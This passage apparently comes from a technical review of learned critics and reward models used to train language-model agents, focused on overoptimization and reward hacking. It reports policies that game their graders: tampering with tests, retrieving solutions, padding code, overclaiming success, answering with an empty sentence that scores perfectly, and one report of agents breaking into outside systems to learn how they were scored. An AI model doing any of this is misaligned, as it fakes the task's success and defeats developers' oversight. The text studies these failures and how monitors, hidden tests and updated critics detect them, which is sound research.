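Gill and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, with 50 batches of 20 tasks and 16 runs per task. The labelled runs for comparison came either from the current training job or from a larger model that had attempted the tasks beforehand. In some versions, four runs in each group always continued to the end. The policy solved 20.8% of the test tasks before training and 35.0% after ordinary training. The last column gives the share of this 14.2-point gain that each version kept:

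| Source of labelled runs | Threshold | Runs always finished | Compute saved | Success rate | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current job | 80% | 4 of 16 | 10.1% | 35.6% | 104% |
| Current job | 70% | 4 of 16 | 25.3% | 32.2% | 80% |
| Current job | 70% | none | 35.5% | 32.8% | 85% |
| Current job | 65% | none | 43.0% | 30.8% | 70% |
| Collected beforehand | 80% | none | 47.3% | 31.9% | 78% |
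| Collected beforehand | 70% | none | 63.0% | 28.3% | 53% |

Gill and colleagues call the version that saved 47.3% comparable to ordinary training because its success rate was within one standard deviation. Each version had only three training runs, so the evidence for this is weak. The difference of 3.1 points has a standard error of about 3.0, so the true loss could be zero or as much as nine points. The loss is probably real, because five of the six versions did worse than ordinary training and the most aggressive one did worst.

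A developer could also save compute by training for fewer batches. Gill and colleagues compare the versions after the same number of batches, so their table doesn't show whether Precog-RM beats ordinary training with the same compute. Progress often slows during training, so stopping an ordinary job halfway might also have preserved much of its gain. The savings also don't count the runs collected beforehand, about 1,200 for the 74 training tasks, compared with 16,000 in the training job.

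Systematic errors matter more here than when a critic scores every run, because predicted and true outcomes appear in the same group. If Precog-RM's predictions are too low, the runs it stops get lower rewards than equally good runs that finish, and subtracting the group's average doesn't correct this. In a replay of completed runs with a threshold of 80%, the predictions lowered the average reward by 0.04. The most cautious version in the table is a reasonable starting point, since it showed no loss and saved a tenth of the compute.

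### Choosing data for fine-tuning

A critic can also select examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate them. This uses the scores only once, before training starts, so the policy can't adapt to the critic as it learns. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter coding model on three sets of 3,673 segments of real users' work. One set contained segments whose code had survived in full, another contained those that the critic scored highest, and the third was random. They then tested each model on SWE-bench Verified:

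| Training data | Tasks solved, out of 500 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 233 | 46.6% |
| Random segments | 231 | 46.2% |
| Selected by the critic | 239 | 47.8% |
| Known to have survived in full | 252 | 50.4% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the critic's scores help to identify useful training examples, but the critic's selection beat the random one by only eight tasks. If run-to-run variation is as large as Bjarnason and colleagues measured for the comparison agent above, the gap between two evaluations of the same agent would have a standard deviation of about 8 to 11 tasks. A gap of eight or more would appear in roughly 30–50% of such comparisons.

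Testing both models on the same tasks could make a small gap more convincing, but only if they succeeded and failed on almost all the same tasks. In an exact test at the 5% level, a gap of eight tasks would be significant if the models' results differed on at most 12 tasks (ten in favour of the critic's selection and two against). Two evaluations of the same agent would typically differ on 60 or more. The result is therefore not good evidence that the critic's selection was better than a random one. Wang and colleagues would need to evaluate each model about 8 to 16 times to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. They would also need to repeat the fine-tuning, because a different random sample could produce a better or worse model.

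The model fine-tuned on data with known outcomes solved 21 more tasks than the one fine-tuned on random data. On the same assumptions, a gap that large would appear in about 1–6% of comparisons between identical agents, so it is harder to attribute to chance. But the model may have improved because it saw more completed coding tasks, whether or not all the code survived. Segments get survival labels only if the agent committed code, while the random set could include questions and abandoned work. Fine-tuning on a random sample of segments with commits would show how much of the gain comes from selecting code that survived.

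## When the agent learns to please the critic

When a critic picks examples for fine-tuning, it scores each run once. In reinforcement learning, it scores new runs after every update, so training can reinforce the same scoring error repeatedly. If a failed run gets the highest score in its group, the update makes the behaviour in that run more likely, and the next batch contains more of it. The policy's runs also become less like the ones the critic was trained on, which makes the scores less reliable. When the score keeps rising while real performance stalls or falls, researchers call it overoptimization or reward hacking.

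### Measuring the pressure

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how much a policy has changed. It is calculated by dividing each run's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, taking the natural logarithm, and averaging over runs the new policy produces. KL is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and is measured in nats.

Best-of-K selection also puts pressure on a critic, because the selected runs differ from the agent's usual ones. Papers on this subject write n for the number of attempts, and the divergence is

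KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from ranking all possible runs by score, with the lowest at 0 and the highest at 1. Choosing the best of n attempts multiplies the probability of a run at rank u by n × u^(n − 1), and the formula is the average logarithm of this factor over the chosen runs. It gives 1.20 nats for 8 attempts, 2.50 for 32 and 10.0 for 60,000.

Suppose 29% of an agent's runs succeed and the critic scores them 0.8, 70% are ordinary failures that it scores 0.2, and 1% are failures that it overrates at 0.95. An idealised form of reinforcement learning multiplies each run's probability by exp(b × score), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A larger b means more pressure towards high scores.

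| b | KL | Average critic score | Successful runs | Overrated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 29% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.26 | 0.82 | 86% | 13% |
| 20 | 1.94 | 0.86 | 59% | 41% |
| 30 | 3.23 | 0.91 | 24% | 76% |

The average score rises in every row, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress. Real training can turn out worse than the table shows, because it can also lead the agent to produce runs that the critic overrates and the original agent would almost never have produced.

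### The 2022 curves

The classic measurements are from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human verdicts were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the humans. They trained smaller critics, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of answers. Then they optimised a language model against the small critics and used the large one to measure the true reward. With d for the square root of KL, the results fitted two curves:

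best-of-n: true reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly the critic's errors reduce it. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the second at d = exp(α/β − 1). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n reward is 0.80 for 8 attempts and 0.96 for 32. It peaks at 1.00 at about 150 attempts and falls to 0.66 by 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using results for up to 1,000 attempts, and the curve then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

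For true reward to fall as the critic's score rises, the critic must make rare large errors, like the overrated failures above, or errors that grow as the policy moves away from the kinds of runs the critic was trained on. Gao and colleagues expected the second cause to matter most in their experiments. A high AUC on old runs does little to rule out either. Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. If a critic's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and the noise is normally distributed or stays within narrow bounds, a higher score still means a higher true reward on average, though the gain is smaller than it looks. When the noise varies as much as the true reward, about half of any apparent gain is real.

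These experiments used GPT-3-era models that wrote single answers, and the paper warns that the curves may not hold once models can deliberately manipulate a grader. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, with no separate critic. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem in those experiments and may have made it worse.

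The main addition concerns the critic's training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of KL and ln M)

where M is the number of comparisons the critic learned from. Moving the policy much further than ln M nats brings no further benefit and risks overoptimization. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises ln M from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by a factor of only 1.4.

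In Aouad and colleagues' experiments with critics of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the peak reward followed this pattern closely. For the smallest critic, plain ln M fitted almost as well, but functions that grow much faster, such as the square root of M, fitted badly. They tested selection and the exponential reweighting used in the table above, but did not train a policy. Their numbers don't apply directly to critics of agent runs, which usually learn from success labels instead of comparisons. The slow growth is consistent with *SWE-RM*, where increasing the training runs from 25,000 to 100,000 improved selection only slightly.

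### Perfect scores and wrong answers

A more recent experiment shows how complete the failure can be. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested process reward models, critics that score each step of a written solution to a maths problem. Two came from Skywork, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and one from Qwen, with 7 billion.

The researchers first edited solutions. Rewording a correct step hardly changed the scores. Inserting a false assumption lowered the Qwen critic's score by 0.78 on average, but the larger Skywork critic's by only 0.15. Next, they used the critics' own weights to search for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of wrong solutions. On eight solutions not used in the search, the string raised the small Skywork critic's average score from 0.31 to 0.92, but the larger one's only from 0.32 to 0.38. It slightly lowered the Qwen critic's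 average score.

Finally, they trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, using only a critic's scores as the reward. With the small Skywork critic, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never got above 3–4%. With the Qwen critic, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This answer scored well because the Qwen critic was built to detect mistakes, and the sentence contains none.

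To measure how much of the Skywork gain came from style, the researchers had the trained policy's solutions to the 2025 problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained policy. Style therefore accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% presumably came from content that looked convincing but was wrong, rather than from better reasoning, since accuracy stayed near zero.

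The Qwen critic was the most resistant to the token search, but it failed the fastest in training. The search could only add words to an existing solution, while training could replace the whole solution. A critic that passes this kind of attack test may therefore still be unsafe to train on.

The policy was also too weak to solve more than about one problem, so it had little to gain from trying to solve them correctly. A policy that could already solve a third of the problems might have improved for a while before the critic's score stopped tracking accuracy. The task was also pure reasoning, with no tool output or environment feedback to expose the policy's mistakes.

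### What an agent's run offers

Few studies seem to have tested this directly on tool-using agents. The clearest case comes from *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents in environments that change as they work. Its developers used its verifier, which includes an LLM judge, as the reward in reinforcement learning. On search tasks, the agent learned to fill its tool calls with increasingly complex code, which led the judge to accept failed runs. Adding a general style check stopped this.

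The evidence is less direct for learned critics of whole coding runs. Overoptimization could explain why *SWE-RM*'s critic-only policy fell behind late in training and why training on another critic's scores led to a collapse, but so could noisy scores. Distinguishing the two explanations would require comparing the critic's average score with the test results throughout training.

An agent's run still gives a policy plenty to exploit, because the agent writes much of the evidence the critic reads:

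- **Claims of success.** The LLM judges in AgentRewardBench often accepted an agent's mistaken account of its own work. Training would reinforce such accounts whenever they raise the score. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies a reward that pays a model for declaring a program correct, whether or not it is. Models that were better at producing evidence a program could check bluffed less.
- **Tests written to pass.** If tested runs usually succeed in the training data, a critic may learn to reward the sight of passing tests. An agent can supply these by testing only easy cases.
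- **Length.** *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes training a model to build web pages, with a judge that read the code and looked at screenshots. The model wrote longer and longer code, which raised its score. A judge whose score came from operating the page in a browser did not have this problem. Length could also help an agent against a critic that cuts off the start of long runs, because early mistakes would drop out of its input.
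- **Silence about problems.** In one task from Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, a model has to link words into a chain and list possible objections to each link. An LLM grader reads the objections along with the answer, so the model can gain by leaving them out. Optimising the model's instructions against this and two other flawed rewards generally increased exploitation and lowered true performance.

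A critic can judge only what the run shows, and an agent that never tries the difficult input leaves no failure in the record. A policy can learn to avoid such inputs without anything resembling intent. More capable agents may also try to find out how they are graded. According to METR, OpenAI agents broke into outside systems during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, apparently to learn how it was scored.

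### Tests and prompted judges fail too

A developer who stops using critics still needs a reward, and agents can exploit the alternatives too. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) cites reports of coding models that overwrote unit tests, deleted assertions or ended programs early to pass. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows, both in theory and with a language model, that rewards can rise while correctness falls when the automatic check is imperfect.

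*The Verification Horizon* reports that a Qwen model looked for ready-made solutions to coding tasks while being trained on test results, even though the Qwen Team had removed later commits from the repositories and switched off network access for tasks that didn't need it. The model retrieved a solution in only 4.3% of runs, but those runs passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all runs. It tampered with the test software in 8.3% of runs, which passed 41% of the time.

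The team then trained with a monitor that reads each run's commands, file edits and network use, and penalises suspicious behaviour. The table separates the runs that passed the tests by whether the monitor flagged them:

| Benchmark | Training | Passed, not flagged | Passed, but flagged | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Tests alone | 36.5% | 41.4% | 77.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Tests and monitor | 65.0% | 0.7% | 65.7% |
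| SWE-bench Pro | Tests alone | 33.4% | 20.6% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Tests and monitor | 50.3% | 0.1% | 50.4% |

Anyone who chose between the policies by test results alone would have picked the one that cheated. But the improvement is probably smaller than it appears, because the same monitor was used both to penalize cheating and to measure it. If the policy learned a shortcut that the monitor misses, that shortcut would appear in the table as honest work.

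How easily a model can exploit a prompted judge depends on the judge's quality. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, with an LLM grading each answer against a list of criteria. Three stronger models, not used in training, judged the same answers. The researchers measured the share of the training grader's newly credited criteria that all three rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger gpt-oss-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

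The gap between the two graders was much wider during training than before it. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o mini wrongly credited about two to four times as many criteria as gpt-oss-120B. Over training, it wrongly credited about seven times as many. A static accuracy test can therefore badly understate the difference between two graders that a policy will train against.

Exploiting a learned critic is probably harder to detect and block than exploiting tests. A developer can see and block an agent's edit to a test file, but a gradual shift towards a more confident tone involves no distinct action to block. A graded score also rewards each small step towards an exploit, while a pass-or-fail test gives no reward until the exploit works.

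### Does exploitation spread?

A policy that learns to fool one grader might also learn to misbehave in other ways. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) cite recent evidence that training on apparently harmless shortcuts can lead to deception, concealed intent and attempts to game oversight, and that some of this behavior persists after later safety training. They suggest that the model learns to treat the grader as something separate from the task.

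None of the experiments above shows this for learned critics of agent runs. Mahmoud and colleagues found no escalation in their setting. They sorted 53,447 wrong credits into types, such as accepting one of two required elements or crediting a claim that the answer only implied. Every type became more frequent during training, but the mix hardly changed. However, their models wrote single answers and had no tests to alter or files to hide, so the result is weak evidence about agents that can do either. The risk seems more serious when the policy learns to tamper with its environment than when it learns to write long answers.

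### Keeping tests in the reward

Real test results limit what a policy can gain by exploiting the critic. But even SWE-RM's mixed reward loses this protection when every attempt in a group fails, so the policy may still learn to exploit the critic on the hardest tasks.

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares training on test results with training on a fixed critic's scores, using short programs. Training on the critic's scores lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average benchmark result from 50.8% to 49.1%, while training on test results raised it to 52.3%. For a version of the model already trained to follow instructions, the critic raised the average by 0.2 points and the tests raised it by 0.8. These results favour using tests where they exist, but don't help with tasks that have no tests.

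### Updating the critic

Another approach is to retrain the critic on the policy's latest runs, so that it learns about new exploits as they appear. Gao and colleagues use their curve to calculate the benefit. If a policy moves a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new critic for each, the true reward ends up β × d × ln k higher than with a single critic. With α = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 5, four stages would raise the reward from 3.0 to 4.7. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same for every new critic, and the researchers didn't test it.

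The Qwen Team's monitor is the closest thing to a test on coding agents. After each stage of training, a reviewing agent read new runs, especially those that had passed the tests or triggered the monitor. The team then added any recurring shortcut to the monitor's list. A learned critic would also need new labels. The training job already produces these on tasks with tests, but on other tasks, people or a slower judge would have to label new runs at every stage.

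Some methods train the critic and the policy together. In RLAC, the critic reads a program and proposes a test case that it predicts the program will fail. An external checker rewards the critic if the program fails the test and the policy if it passes. When Wu and colleagues froze the critic, the share of its test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds. When the critic continued training, the share stayed above 39%. The programs had hardly improved under the frozen critic, so a shortage of errors doesn't explain the fall.

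Adapting the critic had only a small effect on the programs themselves. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the policy reached 93.3% with the adapting critic and 92.1% with the frozen one, a difference of two problems. The difference was clearer in an experiment on writing biographies. Against the frozen critic, the policy cut its false statements from 12.1 to 3.8 per biography, but partly by writing less, as its true statements also fell from 19.6 to 17.8. Against the adapting critic, false statements fell to 4.8 while true ones rose to 21.6. The method depends on a reliable outside check. When the researchers replaced the checker's verdicts with random ones, the policy became slightly less accurate than before training.

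*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes R2M, a method that gives the critic access to the policy's hidden states and updates a small part of the critic after every step. The updates need no new labels, because they treat the answers the critic scores highest as better and those it scores lowest as worse. On a summarisation task, a judge preferred the trained policy's summaries 81.6% of the time, compared with 75.3% when the critic stayed fixed. Updating the critic on its own verdicts without the hidden states lowered the figure to 66.9%, so this kind of self-training can easily give worse results than leaving the critic alone. R2M also can't detect a mistake that the critic makes confidently and consistently, and Huang and colleagues didn't test it on agents.

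### Limiting drift and combining critics

Developers often subtract a penalty proportional to KL from the reward to keep the policy close to where it started. Gao and colleagues found that this worked like stopping early. For any given KL, the true reward was the same with or without the penalty, although they suspected that other settings might give a different result. A limit on drift can prevent the worst outcomes, but it also blocks real improvement, and the right limit depends on both the critic and the optimization method. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further in KL than best-of-n selection does for the same gain, so the 2.50 nats of best-of-32 selection can't be used to judge how far training can safely go.

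Trusting only scores on which several critics agree could remove errors peculiar to one of them. Suppose two critics each overrate 1% of failed runs. If their errors are independent, both overrate only 0.01% of failed runs. If half of their errors are shared, both overrate about 0.5%, which is only half the rate for one critic. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which combining critics reduced overoptimization but, according to the title of one study, did "not eliminate" it.

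Critics' errors overlap to varying degrees. Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining critics, though they didn't try it, because one of theirs rewarded elaborate wrong solutions and the other rewarded empty ones. Mahmoud and colleagues found nearly the same mix of errors in a weak grader and a strong one, which suggests that graders of that kind would share many blind spots.

### Auditing with a separate grader

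Developers also need a measurement the policy has not trained against, because none of these remedies shows whether exploitation is happening. In the medical experiment with the weak grader, scores on HealthBench, a separate benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. The training grader's score was still at or near its highest at the end, so a developer watching only that score would have had no reason to stop.

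For coding agents, the best check on the critic is probably a set of tasks with hidden tests that play no part in training, together with people who read a sample of the runs. The developer can plot the critic's score against the hidden test results and stop training when the two diverge. A second LLM judge is cheaper, but it may share the critic's weaknesses, and it shouldn't use the same rubric. On Mahmoud and colleagues' questions, even after training with the strong grader, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the rubric mostly rewarded completeness.

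For cases where an outside grader is too expensive, the same researchers offer a substitute that uses only the policy. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and the researchers compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In all four training runs, they were closest within 100 steps of the point where the three outside judges' scores peaked. The method requires a written rubric, so it would suit a prompted judge better than a critic that outputs only a number.

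Developers can run some checks on a critic before training an agent against it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares deliberately weakened graders with an exact check on a set of constructed cases, then uses the graders in training. One grader that gave too much credit lowered the policy's true reward in every repetition, and a second, built differently, lowered it further. A developer could similarly build runs with known faults and see which ones the critic misses.

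Biddulph and Carroll suggest searching for exploits by optimising the agent's written instructions, rather than its weights, against the reward. A person can read the resulting instructions, which often describe the exploit plainly. The search took between a twentieth and a 160th as many model calls as reinforcement learning. However, their tasks were simple and required a single answer, and in most of the experiments they told the optimiser to look for loopholes. An exploit that unfolds over a hundred tool calls might be harder to find this way.
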